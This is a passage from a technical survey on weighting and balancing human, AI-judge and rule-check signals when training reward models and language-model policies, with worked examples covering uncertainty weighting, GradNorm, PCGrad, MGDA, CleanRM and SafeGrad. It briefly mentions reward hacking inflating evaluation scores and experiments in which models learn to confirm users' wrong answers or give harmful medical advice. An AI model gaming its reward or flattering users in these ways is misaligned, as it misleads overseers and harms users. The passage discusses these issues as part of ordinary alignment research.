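Without the second term, the minimum would lie at an infinite τ, where every loss disappears. With it, setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives

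−L/τ³ + 1/τ = 0, so τ² = L.

Substituting this back leaves ½ + ½ log L, so each loss enters the total as half its logarithm. Multiplying a loss by 100 adds a constant to its logarithm, and a constant has no gradient, so the unit drops out. The effective weight on the original loss is 1/(2L). In the running example, with raw ratings from 1 to 10, the weights come out as follows:

| Signal and stage of training | Loss L | Weight 1/(2L) | Typical gradient on the output, before and after weighting |
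|---|---|---|---|
| AI ratings, at the start | 40 | 0.0125 | 12.6 → 0.16 |
| AI ratings, once the network predicts the average | 4 | 0.125 | 4 → 0.5 |
| Human comparisons or rule checks, at the start | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.5 → 0.36 |

The ratings' gradient starts at less than half that of the comparisons and then rises to about 1.4 times it, with no sweep and no manual rescaling. (For comparisons and rule checks, whose errors don't follow a bell curve, the formula is only an approximation.)

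The side effect is that a signal's weight grows as its loss falls. Suppose the network starts to memorise the AI ratings and its typical error drops from 2 to 0.2. The loss falls from 4 to 0.04, and the weight rises from 0.125 to 12.5. The weighted gradient then grows tenfold, from 0.5 to 5, whereas the unweighted gradient would have shrunk tenfold, from 4 to 0.4. The effect is milder for rule checks. As the network becomes confident and correct on every check, the unweighted gradient approaches zero but the weighted one approaches 0.5, so the signal continues to change the shared parameters after the network has learned it. Setting a minimum value for τ limits both effects.

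The loss also measures how well the network can predict a label, not how accurate the label is. A judge that scored every answer by its length would be easy to predict. If the loss on its ratings fell to 0.04, they would get a weight of 12.5. Human comparisons in which labellers choose the better answer 70% of the time have a loss of at least 0.61, so their weight can't exceed about 0.82. A test of whether code runs may be perfectly accurate, but uncertainty weighting would still give it a low weight if the network couldn't easily predict the result from the code. GradNorm, which sets weights from the sizes of gradients, doesn't measure accuracy either.

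### Measuring reliability with a known reward

Reliability can also be measured separately, before training. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did this for β, which they call the rationality coefficient. They note that earlier work usually set β to 1 or another fixed value for every type of feedback. They give people a known reward function, ask for feedback as if it were their own, and find the β that makes those people's choices most probable.

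They tested it in small grid worlds, where the reward depended on the colours of the cells an agent crossed. Simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, or a signal to stop the agent partway. The researchers fitted β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then used five more pieces to infer an unknown reward from 1,000 possibilities. When the feedback was noisy, inferences with the fitted β were much better than with β = 1 and about as good as with the true β.

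Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a labeller wrongly picks an answer that is worse by 1. With β = 1, the formula gives that mistake a probability of 27% under the true reward. With β = 10, the probability is less than 0.005%, so a single mistake nearly rules out the true reward. If β is too low, the learner draws conclusions more slowly, but later labels can still correct it. A developer who isn't sure how reliable a group of labellers is should therefore choose a low estimate of β.

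Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases instead of random errors. Fitting β helped when people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. β only adjusts how random choices are assumed to be, so it can't reproduce a consistent error in one direction. Even where fitting helped, the results were often much worse than those from a learner that knew the exact bias.

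A study with seven people gave similar results. Each person gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards, with slippery controls that made the demonstrations difficult. The researchers fitted β on four rewards and tested it on the fifth. Using the fitted β improved learning from the demonstrations, where people made many mistakes, and did not harm learning from the comparisons, where they made few. The improvement was especially large when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request.

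A developer could calibrate labellers and AI judges in a similar way by giving them pairs with a known better answer, such as a correct proof and a copy with a planted error. But a β measured on planted errors may not apply to judgements of tone or safety. Even in the grid worlds, the best-fitting β for an optimistic person varied between rewards.

### Results from mixed feedback

In the experiments above, the learner was given the form of the reward and only had to infer a few numbers. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) combined more types of feedback in ten harder simulated environments, with tasks involving walking robots, a robot arm and highway driving. They simulated six types: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. For each type they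 trained a separate reward model on 10,000 examples, using squared error for numerical feedback and the preference loss for the rest.

They then combined the six models' outputs, once with a plain average and once with more weight on models that were more certain. They estimated certainty from how much slightly different versions of the same model disagreed. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the combination matched the best single type of feedback. For Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it did no better than the single types did on average, and sometimes worse. In preliminary experiments, some selected combinations did better than all six types together.

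These mixed results came under favourable conditions. The simulated feedback all derived from the environment's true reward or from an expert trained on it, so no type favoured a different goal, as a judge with a taste for long answers would. Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward was a poor guide to how well a policy trained on it would perform. In the Ant environment, the reward models correlated highly with the true reward but the policies did badly, and in Humanoid, policies came close to the expert despite low correlations. So even an accurate estimate of each signal's noise might not lead to the weights that train the best policy. (The certainty estimates have a further weakness: versions of a model that learn from the same biased labels can agree closely and still be wrong.)

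For language models, *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* more directly tests training on two kinds of label together. The researchers gave a shared network two outputs. One learned from comparisons, using the preference loss, and the other learned from ratings of several qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity, using squared error. They added the two losses without weights and scored the results on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers.

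Training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model jointly on 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 human-rated answers raised the preference output's average score from 64.2 to 71.0 and the rating output's from 55.8 to 65.4. The preference output improved most on safety, from 66.2 to 81.1. With 400,000 comparisons and 240,000 answers rated by a GPT model, joint training raised the preference output's average from 68.2 to 72.8 and the rating output's from 50.6 to 63.6. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on the smaller dataset, the rating output rose from 66.0 to 79.9, a larger gain than in the Gemma model. The ratings were relatively scarce or unreliable, which may explain why their output benefited more from the shared network.

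Sharing the network worked better than averaging the scores of two separate models. The team trained one model on comparisons and another on ratings, then used their average score to choose the best of many answers. As the number of candidates grew, a stronger reward model trained on human preferences scored these choices lower than those the comparison model made alone. The weak rating model had made the average a less reliable guide to the best answer.

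These gains don't show that equal weights are best, since the main experiments compare joint training with separate training, not different weights. The squared error is summed over all the rated qualities, so adding a quality gives the ratings more influence even if the weights stay the same. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that joint training eventually makes both outputs more accurate than training either alone. One assumption is that the ratings, taken together, correlate positively with the preferences, so the proof covers signals that broadly agree, which are the easiest to combine.

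### When a signal is precise but biased

Precision weighting is optimal only if noise is the only difference between the labels. Suppose a developer wants to know how much better one answer is than a shorter one. Human estimates of this gap have an error with a standard deviation of 1 and no bias. An AI judge's estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.5, but the judge favours length and overstates the gap by 0.8 on average. (A bias shared by every answer would cancel in the gap.)

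The precisions are 1 for the human labels and 1/0.5² = 4 for the AI labels, so the AI gets 80% of the weight. The combined estimate has a bias of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With 100 labels of each kind, its variance is

0.2² × 1/100 + 0.8² × 0.25/100 = 0.002,

and its mean squared error is 0.64² + 0.002, or about 0.41. The human labels alone have a mean squared error of 1/100 = 0.01, so adding the AI labels makes the estimate about 41 times worse.

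Collecting more labels reduces the variance but not the bias. With one label of each kind, the combination has an error of 0.61, against 1 for the human label alone. With two of each, the human labels alone are slightly better, and their advantage grows with more labels. The best weight for the AI labels also falls as the number of labels grows. With 100 of each kind, it is about 1.5%, and even at that weight the error is only slightly lower than with no AI labels. AI labels are cheap, so developers tend to collect them in the large quantities at which bias matters most.

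Uncertainty weighting gives a worse estimate when it learns the noise levels from the data. The weighted estimate is close to the AI labels, which are precise but biased, so human labels that disagree with them look noisier than they are, while the AI labels' apparent precision is nearly correct. Re-estimating the noise from these apparent errors raises the AI labels' share of the weight above 80%, which moves the estimate even closer to them. The share settles at about 85%, with a bias of 0.68 and a mean squared error of 0.46.

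A fixed-weight sweep does better here if the developer judges the results on held-out human labels. The developer would see the estimate get worse as the weight on the AI's labels increased, and would choose a weight near zero. The sweep doesn't require a model of the errors, because the developer compares the outcomes with trusted labels.

Labels may also disagree because the labellers were judging different qualities. This is why Anthropic's helpfulness-only reward models did worse than chance on harmlessness. No noise level can describe this kind of disagreement, because treating both sets of labels as noisy measurements of a single reward would imply that one set is wrong more often than right. A reward model with a separate output for each quality handles the difference better than one with a single score, but training must still combine the outputs later.

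*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) addresses conflicts between sources, using the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A method that learns from what she says will infer with high confidence that she prefers toast, and one that learns from what she does will infer the same about cake. At least one of them rests on a wrong assumption, and it's not clear which. Multiplying the two probability distributions can produce a confident answer that neither source supports. Suppose one source puts a feature's value at 0 and the other puts it at 10, each with an assumed standard deviation of 1. The product is a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so each source's estimate lies about seven standard deviations away. The curve would be just as narrow if both sources had put the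 value at 5.

An alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, keeps a wider range of possible rewards. It simulates agents that pursue each of the two original rewards, mixes their behaviour in random proportions, and finds a reward that would explain each mixture. Following any of the resulting rewards provably does at least as well, measured by the true reward, as following the worse of the two original ones.

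The team tested this in a toy kitchen. Flour could become pasta or dough, and dough could become cake or toast, but no step could be reversed. If one source favoured cake and the other toast, the ideal agent would make dough, which is useful for both, and then stop until it learned more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues held the reward for toast at 1 and varied the reward for cake between 0.01 and 0.7. Their method and a variant of it were the least likely to let the toast reward overwhelm the cake reward, though the agent sometimes did nothing. Working with behaviour instead of raw reward values gave some protection against differences in scale.

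The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the environment's rules are known, and the authors warn that it could require too much computation in realistic settings. A reward model that outputs a single number also can't represent such a range. Developers can still apply the idea when they collect labels. If a person and an AI judge disagree about a pair of answers, developers can ask a second person instead of averaging the two verdicts.

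### Correcting noisy labels with a few trusted ones

A developer can use a small set of trusted labels to measure a bias that precision weighting misses. In the earlier example, precision weighting averaged the human and AI estimates, giving the human ones 20% of the weight. The averages of the 100 human and 100 AI estimates differ by about 0.8, with a standard error of only 0.11. The developer could subtract this difference from the AI's estimates for similar pairs that no person has judged.

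*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to labels that mark single answers as good or bad. It estimates two error rates for each answer: μ, the chance that a good answer gets a bad label, and ν, the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. A small network predicts both rates from the text and is trained so that the corrected noisy labels, paired with their texts, match the trusted ones as closely as possible.

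The reward model then learns from a corrected loss. Write ℓ₁ for the loss if the answer is really good and ℓ₀ for the loss if it is really bad. An answer labelled good contributes

((1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν),

and one labelled bad contributes

((1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁) / (1 − μ − ν).

Suppose μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3. A good answer gets a good label 90% of the time, which contributes (0.7ℓ₁ − 0.1ℓ₀)/0.6, and a bad label 10% of the time, which contributes (0.9ℓ₀ − 0.3ℓ₁)/0.6. On average the ℓ₀ terms cancel and ℓ₁ remains, as if the label had been correct. The correction works only if μ + ν is below 1, which means the labels are better than chance. If μ + ν is close to 1, dividing by 1 − μ − ν magnifies every label's contribution, and training becomes very noisy.

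Pan and colleagues tested this on three datasets. They kept 5% of the original labels as trusted and flipped some of the rest at random, at rates that varied from answer to answer. They measured accuracy with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
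| CleanRM with one error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best earlier method without trusted labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Best earlier method with trusted labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Trusted labels alone made little difference, since the best earlier method that used them barely beat the best one that didn't. CleanRM's advantage depended heavily on estimating separate error rates for each answer (second row). The improvement also carried over to policy training. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, using the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models. Its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.794 with CleanRM and 0.665 without correction.

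The experiment is easier than the real problem in two ways. The researchers created the errors by flipping labels at random, at higher rates for some answers than others, instead of using an AI judge with real preferences. The trusted labels were also "clean" only in that nobody had flipped them. Those from UltraFeedback, for example, originally came from a GPT model. If that model favoured long answers, the trusted labels would contain the same bias, and the correction would preserve it.

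When no trusted labels are available, agreement among annotators can provide some of the same information. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, alternate between estimating the true preference for each pair and estimating how often each annotator is right. They then give more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. The weights lie between 0.5 and 1, so a pair that splits the annotators evenly still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one. They use the weights to train a policy directly on preferences, without a reward model, but the same weights could multiply a reward model's preference loss.

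The danger is that annotators can agree because they share a mistake. If three AI judges favour length and two people don't, the judges will often outvote the people on answers of different lengths. The procedure of Huang and colleagues would then tend to rate the judges as reliable and the people as careless. The two approaches can therefore detect different errors:

| Error | Agreement among annotators | A few trusted labels |
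|---|---|---|
| One careless annotator | Detects it | Detect it if they include enough of that annotator's work |
| A bias that most annotators share | Mistakes it for the truth | Detect it if they cover the affected answers |
| Errors on a rare kind of prompt | Detects them only if annotators disagree there | Usually too few to tell |
| A bias in the trusted labels | Not applicable | Can't detect it |

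Rare prompts are a problem for safety because dangerous requests may make up a small part of the data. If a developer has 20,000 labels and trusts 5% of them, a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the data will have about 10 trusted labels. If the AI judge is right about 60% of such prompts, an estimate from 10 labels has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, which is barely enough to distinguish this judge from one that is right 90% of the time. The developer could collect extra trusted labels for rare prompts, but would have to reweight the trusted labels to restore the original mix of prompts, because CleanRM matches the whole trusted set to the whole noisy set.

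## Balancing gradients during training

A loss weight fixed before training doesn't adjust when the gradients change size. In the running example, a weight that balances the AI ratings on the first step is about three times too low once the network has learned the average rating. Gradient balancing recalculates the weights during training or edits the gradients directly. Most of the methods come from computer vision, where one network might predict distances, object outlines and surface angles from the same photograph. Some methods correct gradients of unequal length and others deal with gradients that point in opposing directions, but a method that does one often doesn't do the other.

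### GradNorm step by step

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2018), in *GradNorm*, proposed adjusting the loss weights during training so that all tasks learn at similar rates. On each batch, the method goes through five steps:

1. For each signal, measure the norm of the weighted loss's gradient on some of the shared parameters, usually the last shared layer.
2. Divide the signal's current loss by its loss at the start of training, which gives the fraction that remains. Then divide by the average fraction over all signals to get a relative rate. A rate above 1 means that the signal is learning more slowly than average.
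3. Set a target norm for each signal, equal to the average norm times the relative rate raised to a power α.
4. Move each weight slightly in the direction that brings its norm closer to the target, while holding the target fixed.
5. Rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of signals. Otherwise they would also change the overall learning rate.

Suppose two signals each have a weight of 1, with gradient norms of 10 and 1. Their losses have fallen to 0.5 and 0.9 of their starting values, and α is 1. The average norm is 5.5 and the average fraction is 0.7, so the targets are

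5.5 × 0.5/0.7 ≈ 3.9 and 5.5 × 0.9/0.7 ≈ 7.1.

Weights of 0.39 and 7.1 would meet these targets, and rescaling them to add up to 2 gives about 0.1 and 1.9. The slow signal's gradient would then be 1.8 times as long as the fast one's, instead of a tenth as long. GradNorm approaches these values gradually. Chen and colleagues updated the weights using Adam with a learning rate of 0.025, so the first step would move them only to about 0.975 and 1.025. Getting to 0.1 and 1.9 would take at least 36 steps, and the targets would keep changing along the way.

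The unit of a loss does not affect the balance GradNorm reaches. Multiplying one loss by 100 makes its gradient 100 times as long but leaves the remaining fraction unchanged, so its weight relative to the others settles at a hundredth of what it was. Setting α to 0 removes the adjustment for speed, and GradNorm then aims for gradients of equal length.

Chen and colleagues first tested GradNorm on artificial tasks that were statistically identical except for the scale of their outputs. With two tasks whose outputs had scales of 1 and 100, the squared errors differed by a factor of about 10,000. Under equal weights, the large-scale task prevented the network from learning the small-scale one. GradNorm raised the small-scale task's weight and achieved a lower test error. The researchers measured this error by dividing each task's loss by its initial value and adding the results, because the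 large-scale task would have dominated a sum of the raw losses. GradNorm also did better than equal weights with ten tasks of varying scale. With uncertainty weighting, the network improved quickly at first but then got worse, because the weights grew without limit as the losses fell.

In a test on photographs of rooms, none of 100 networks trained with random fixed loss weights for 15,000 steps each did as well as a network trained with GradNorm for the same number of steps. Retraining with the loss weights fixed at their averages from a GradNorm run worked nearly as well as GradNorm itself, and slightly better on some measures. A developer could therefore run GradNorm once to find the weights, then reuse them in later runs without measuring gradients again.

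Results from bioacoustics are less encouraging. Vali Zadeh and Tomforde (2026), in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Multi-Task Bioacoustic Classification of Bird Species*, trained networks to identify both the species and the type of call in forest recordings. GradNorm was competitive on call types with some of the pretrained networks, but it was consistently worse than the other weighting methods on species and used more computation and memory. No method was best in every case, and hand-tuned fixed weights remained competitive.

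### Dynamic weight averaging

Dynamic weight averaging also gives more weight to slow tasks, but it uses only the loss values, which training computes anyway. Vandenhende, Georgoulis and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks*, give the formula for N tasks as

wᵢ = N × exp(ρᵢ/T) / Σ exp(ρⱼ/T),

where ρᵢ is a task's latest loss divided by the loss before it, and T controls how strongly the weights respond. If one loss has just fallen by 20% and another by 2%, the ratios are 0.8 and 0.98. With T = 1, the weights come out at 0.91 and 1.09.

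Such small changes can't correct a difference in scale. While all the losses are falling, every ratio lies between 0 and 1, so with T = 1 the largest weight can be at most about 2.7 times the smallest. In the running example, the AI ratings' gradient starts about 25 times as long as the comparisons' gradient. Weights of 0.91 for the ratings and 1.09 for the comparisons would leave it about 21 times as long. Vandenhende and colleagues therefore warn that the losses must have similar magnitudes beforehand.

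### Gradients that point in opposing directions

Reweighting changes the length of each gradient but not its direction. Suppose that, for two shared parameters, the gradient is h = (1, 0) from the human comparisons and a = (−6, 8) from the AI ratings. Their lengths are 1 and 10, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.6. Training subtracts the combined gradient from the parameters, so a small step lowers a signal's loss if the combined gradient has a positive dot product with that signal's gradient. The plain sum is (−5, 8), and its dot product with h is −5, so a small step raises the loss on human comparisons.

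Gradient surgery removes the opposing part. In PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020, each gradient loses its component along any gradient it conflicts with:

a′ = a − (a·h / ‖h‖²) h = (−6, 8) + 6 × (1, 0) = (0, 8)

h′ = h − (h·a / ‖a‖²) a = (1, 0) + 0.06 × (−6, 8) = (0.64, 0.48)

The new sum is (0.64, 8.48), which lowers both losses. But the projected gradients have lengths of 8 and 0.8, so the ratio is still ten to one. With two signals, projection always shortens conflicting gradients by the same proportion. It leaves them unchanged when they don't conflict, however unequal they are.

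A developer can also protect one signal by projecting only the other. Keeping h intact and adding a′ gives (1, 8), which lowers the human loss as fast as training on human comparisons alone would. Protecting the AI ratings instead gives (−5.36, 8.48), which raises the human loss. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) gives rewards for completing a task priority over regularisers such as rewards for moving smoothly, and treats rewards of the same rank symmetrically. The same method could rank a safety rule above a style preference, which balancing scales cannot do.

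*NeuronGuard* (2026), a method for preserving safety while a model learns a user's task, picks at random which gradient to project so that neither objective is systematically favored. This treats the objectives evenly only if their gradients have similar lengths. In the example here, alternating at random between (1, 8) and (−5.36, 8.48) would still raise the human loss on average.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for a direction that lowers every loss. It uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.94 for h and 0.06 for a, which gives (0.57, 0.50), and both losses fall by the same amount. If the shortest average has length zero, no small step can improve every signal at once, and MGDA stops.

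MGDA reverses the usual scale problem. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the shortest gradient mainly determines the update. If the AI gradient were (6, 8), so that the two signals agreed, MGDA would put all the weight on h. Asking the AI judge for ratings out of 100 would increase the ratings' influence in a plain sum but decrease it under MGDA.

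The table compares the methods on the original example, with losses falling by the amounts shown for each unit of learning rate:

| Method | Combined gradient | Fall in human loss | Fall in AI loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−5, 8) | −5 (a rise) | 94 |
| Equal lengths (GradNorm's aim with α = 0) | (0.73, 1.45) | 0.73 | 7.3 |
| PCGrad | (0.64, 8.48) | 0.64 | 64 |
| Projection that protects h | (1, 8) | 1 | 58 |
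| MGDA | (0.57, 0.50) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Making the gradients equally long was enough to stop the human loss from rising, as it always is with two signals and a small enough step. With three signals, it may not be enough. If two AI judges' gradients both have a cosine of −0.6 with the human gradient and all three have length 1, the sum's dot product with the human gradient is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so a small training step raises the human loss. Gradient surgery can therefore help when two judges share a bias, because their combined gradients can outweigh the human gradient even after balancing.

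Adam can also undo the benefit of a projection. If a were (−8, 6), PCGrad's sum would be (0.36, 6.48), and plain gradient descent with it would lower both losses. But Adam's first step moves both parameters by about the same amount, as if the gradient were (1, 1). This raises the AI loss because the dot product of (1, 1) and a is −8 + 6, which is negative.

### Memory and time on a large model

A plain weighted sum of the losses needs one backward pass through the network. Most methods that compare gradients need a separate gradient for each signal, and *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) notes that the extra computation and memory grow in proportion to the number of tasks. For a model with 7 billion shared parameters, one gradient at two bytes per parameter takes 14 GB, so storing three takes 42 GB.

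| Method | Corrects unequal scale | Removes conflict | Extra work on each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | Yes | No | One gradient per signal, usually on one layer |
| Dynamic weight averaging | No | No | Almost none |
| PCGrad | No | Yes | One full gradient per signal |
| MGDA | No, favours the shortest gradient | Yes | One gradient per signal and a small optimisation |
| MGDA on gradients of length 1 | Yes | Yes | The same as MGDA |

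The extra training time depends on how the labels are arranged. If each answer has only one kind of label, a developer can backpropagate the human, AI and rule examples separately with about the same total computation as one mixed batch. Training takes longer when the same answer has labels from several signals, because the network then needs a separate backward pass for each signal. Answers normally have several labels when a policy is trained on several rewards.

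Gradients can be balanced with less computation. GradNorm added only about 5% to training time on one vision dataset because it measured gradients at the last shared layer. Li and colleagues similarly used the gradients of a language model's last layer to set the direction of the update. However, Mao and colleagues found in vision networks that this shortcut can noticeably harm some methods. Another option is to train only small matrices added to a frozen network (LoRA), so that each gradient covers a small fraction of the parameters.

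### Is a plain weighted sum good enough?

Kurin and colleagues doubted that specialised optimisers were worth the added complexity. They compared several, including PCGrad and MGDA, with a plain sum of the losses in which every weight was 1. They trained the plain sum with regularisation commonly used for single tasks, such as early stopping, penalties on large parameters, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. No specialised optimiser consistently did better than the plain sum in supervised or reinforcement learning. On Multi-MNIST, a two-task benchmark, the confidence intervals from ten runs overlapped. They suggest that specialised optimisers help mainly by reducing overfitting, which simpler methods can also do.

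This result comes from experiments in which the losses were already roughly comparable, which oversight signals may not be. CelebA, one of the supervised benchmarks, consists of 40 classification tasks, and the reinforcement-learning experiments used normalised rewards. Setting every weight to 1 has a definite meaning in that setting, but not for an AI judge whose ratings could as easily run to 100 as to 10. The experiments support standardising the signals and using a plain sum before trying anything more complicated.

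In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) examined whether varying the weights in a weighted sum of task losses can reach every Pareto-optimal solution, meaning every solution where no task can be improved without making another worse. For linear networks trained with squared error, they proved that weighted sums can miss some of these solutions, particularly balanced ones, when the shared layer has fewer features than there are tasks.

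For example, suppose a shared layer has room for only one feature to predict three signals, and the best predictions for any two signals correlate at −0.2. The layer can learn any of three lopsided features, each explaining 80% of the predictable variation in a different signal and 20% in each of the other two. It can also learn a balanced feature that explains 36% in all three, and no feature explains more than 36% in every signal. With weights that add up to 1, the balanced feature always scores 0.36. The three lopsided features score 0.4 on average whatever the weights are, so at least one of them always scores higher, and a developer can't find the balanced solution by sweeping the weights.

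Hu and colleagues show that, for a layer with one feature, the problem depends on the signs of the correlations between signals. It can arise when reversing the sign of some signals can't make all the correlations non-negative. In this example, reversing one signal still leaves the other two negatively correlated. Signals that broadly agree don't cause the problem, and neither can two signals alone, because reversing one makes a negative correlation positive.

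In their linear model, the trade-off disappears when there are at least as many shared features as tasks, because every task can then reach its lowest possible loss at once, whatever positive weights are used. Hu and colleagues say the same holds for non-linear networks that are wide enough. A large reward model has thousands of features and may have only three signals, so the proof gives little reason to abandon weighted sums there, at least for fitting the training labels. The argument depends on each signal having a separate output. If human and AI labels train the same score and disagree about which answer is better, even a wider network cannot fit both. A policy has a similar problem because it must give one answer that is both helpful and safe.

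The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Kurin and colleagues report results on benchmarks with comparable losses, while Hu and colleagues prove what can happen when capacity is scarce. Neither group tested signals that differ in reliability.

### Tests in language-model alignment

A brief search found no published test of GradNorm, PCGrad or MGDA on a reward model that learns from several kinds of label. The alignment tests it did find apply gradient methods to the policy rather than the reward model. The joint training on comparisons and ratings described earlier achieved its gains with an unweighted sum of losses.

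Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. To stop MGDA from giving more weight to the shorter gradient, they divided each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before finding the shortest average. On a test set from PKU-SafeRLHF, plain MGDA scored 7.3 for helpfulness and 5.9 for harmlessness. Dividing by length raised these scores to 7.5 and 7.9, and dividing by squared length raised them to 7.7 and 6.8. The scores came from the same reward models that trained the policy, so reward hacking could have inflated them, but GPT-4o's verdicts on separate prompts also favoured dividing by length.

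That preference makes sense. The shortest weighted average of two gradients of length 1 is always their midpoint, so MGDA's optimisation always gives them equal weight. The method reduces to adding two equally long gradients, as GradNorm would with α = 0, and the improvement over plain MGDA comes from the rescaling. Dividing each gradient by its squared length instead makes the longer gradient the shorter one, which gives more influence to whichever signal had the larger gradient. Li and colleagues argue that a large gradient means the objective still needs work, but it may only mean that the reward has a large scale.

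They also multiplied the equally long gradients by chosen priorities and compared this with a weighted sum of rewards. Their version usually did better with priorities of 0.4 and 0.6, but the weighted sum was slightly better with 0.2 and 0.8. The formula they give for the weighted sum adds the reward models' scores without first putting them on a common scale, so some of their version's advantage may have come from correcting for differences in scale.

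*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared its gradient method with baselines including GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. When two gradients agree, ORPG shifts their sum towards a more balanced one, in which a length ratio of 10 to 1 becomes about 3 to 1. The shift is larger when their directions are closer, so unrelated gradients stay as unequal as before. When gradients conflict, ORPG uses PCGrad if the objectives have equal standing and one-sided projection if one has priority.

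When Qwen3-4B was trained for helpfulness and safety, ORPG averaged 5.59 for helpfulness and 6.90 for safety, while the best baseline on each reached 5.17 and 6.46. Most of the improvement came from adjusting gradients that agreed, and handling conflicts contributed less. The scores apparently came from the same models that supplied the rewards, so they share the weakness of Li and colleagues' first test. A second experiment is easier to trust because correctness on mathematics problems doesn't depend on a reward model. Fang and colleagues gave correctness priority over brevity in this experiment, and ORPG had the highest average accuracy, 66.7%. Its answers averaged 2,554 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 1,392 for the method with the shortest answers.

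Developers also use gradient surgery to protect a model's safety training from a user's data. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on 1,000 user examples, some of them harmful, and 100 trusted safety examples. When the user's gradient conflicted with the safety gradient, it removed the conflicting component from the user's gradient and left the safety gradient unchanged. With a quarter of the user data harmful, 4.2% of the model's answers to harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with 37.5% when the safety examples were simply mixed into the user data. Both methods reached about 94% accuracy on the user's task.

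Projection probably doesn't account for most of SafeGrad's improvement. The average cosine between the user's gradient and the safety gradient was 0.02 with clean user data and −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful. At −0.05, projection removes a component only a twentieth as long as the user's gradient. If the two gradients were simply added, the safety loss would rise only if the user's gradient were more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient. Some individual steps may have had much stronger conflicts than the average, however. SafeGrad also replaced the usual safety loss with a KL penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities on the safety examples close to those of the original model, and that change could account for much of the improvement.

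*Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, supports this suspicion. It compares seven methods for teaching models a narrow task without side effects elsewhere, using a limited set of alignment examples. Only one, gradient projection, edits the gradients of separate losses. The others change the data mix, the loss, or the form that updates to the model can take. In one experiment, the aim was to teach Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice without the bad behaviour spreading to other subjects. A KL penalty and a method that trains on preference pairs gave the best trade-offs.

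In the other experiment, a small Gemma model became more willing to confirm wrong answers after learning arithmetic from examples in which the user was always right. Gradient projection had the best combination of mathematical ability and honesty, but the confidence intervals over six runs were wide. Azarbal and colleagues also found that alignment examples mainly protect behaviour on similar subjects. Only arithmetic examples prevented false confirmations on the arithmetic test. The same limit should apply to a protected safety gradient, which can't represent risks its examples leave out.

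### When a signal is slow because its labels are wrong

GradNorm is designed to make all tasks train at the same speed, on the assumption that a slow task needs more weight. That is reasonable in computer vision when the labels are accurate, but an oversight signal can also train slowly because no network could predict its labels.

Suppose two rule checks both start with a loss of 0.69. One is accurate, and its loss has fallen to 0.07. A bug in the other flips 30% of its verdicts at random, so its loss can't go below 0.61 on new answers. At that minimum, the faulty check still has 88% of its starting loss, while the accurate one has 10%. With α = 1, GradNorm's target gradient norm is therefore nearly nine times as large for the faulty check as for the accurate one. With α = 1.5, the value that worked best on the room photographs, the factor is about 26. When the faulty check's loss is near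 its minimum, its gradient is mostly random variation between batches, which a higher weight amplifies. Over repeated passes through the data, the network may also memorise the wrong verdicts.

Uncertainty weighting would do the opposite here, giving weights of about 7.1 to the accurate check and 0.82 to the faulty one. Vandenhende and colleagues suggest that it suits noisy labels, and that weighting difficult tasks more heavily makes sense when labels are clean. Oversight signals include both noisy and clean labels, and a developer can't tell which are which from the loss alone. For example, human comparisons that are right 70% of the time have the same minimum loss as the faulty check, but a developer may well want to give them more influence.

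Chen and colleagues had a related problem with photographs of faces. Their networks never learned to detect glasses or head direction, and always predicted the most common answer. GradNorm tends to keep raising the weights of such tasks, so they proposed detecting these tasks during training and leaving them out of the calculation.

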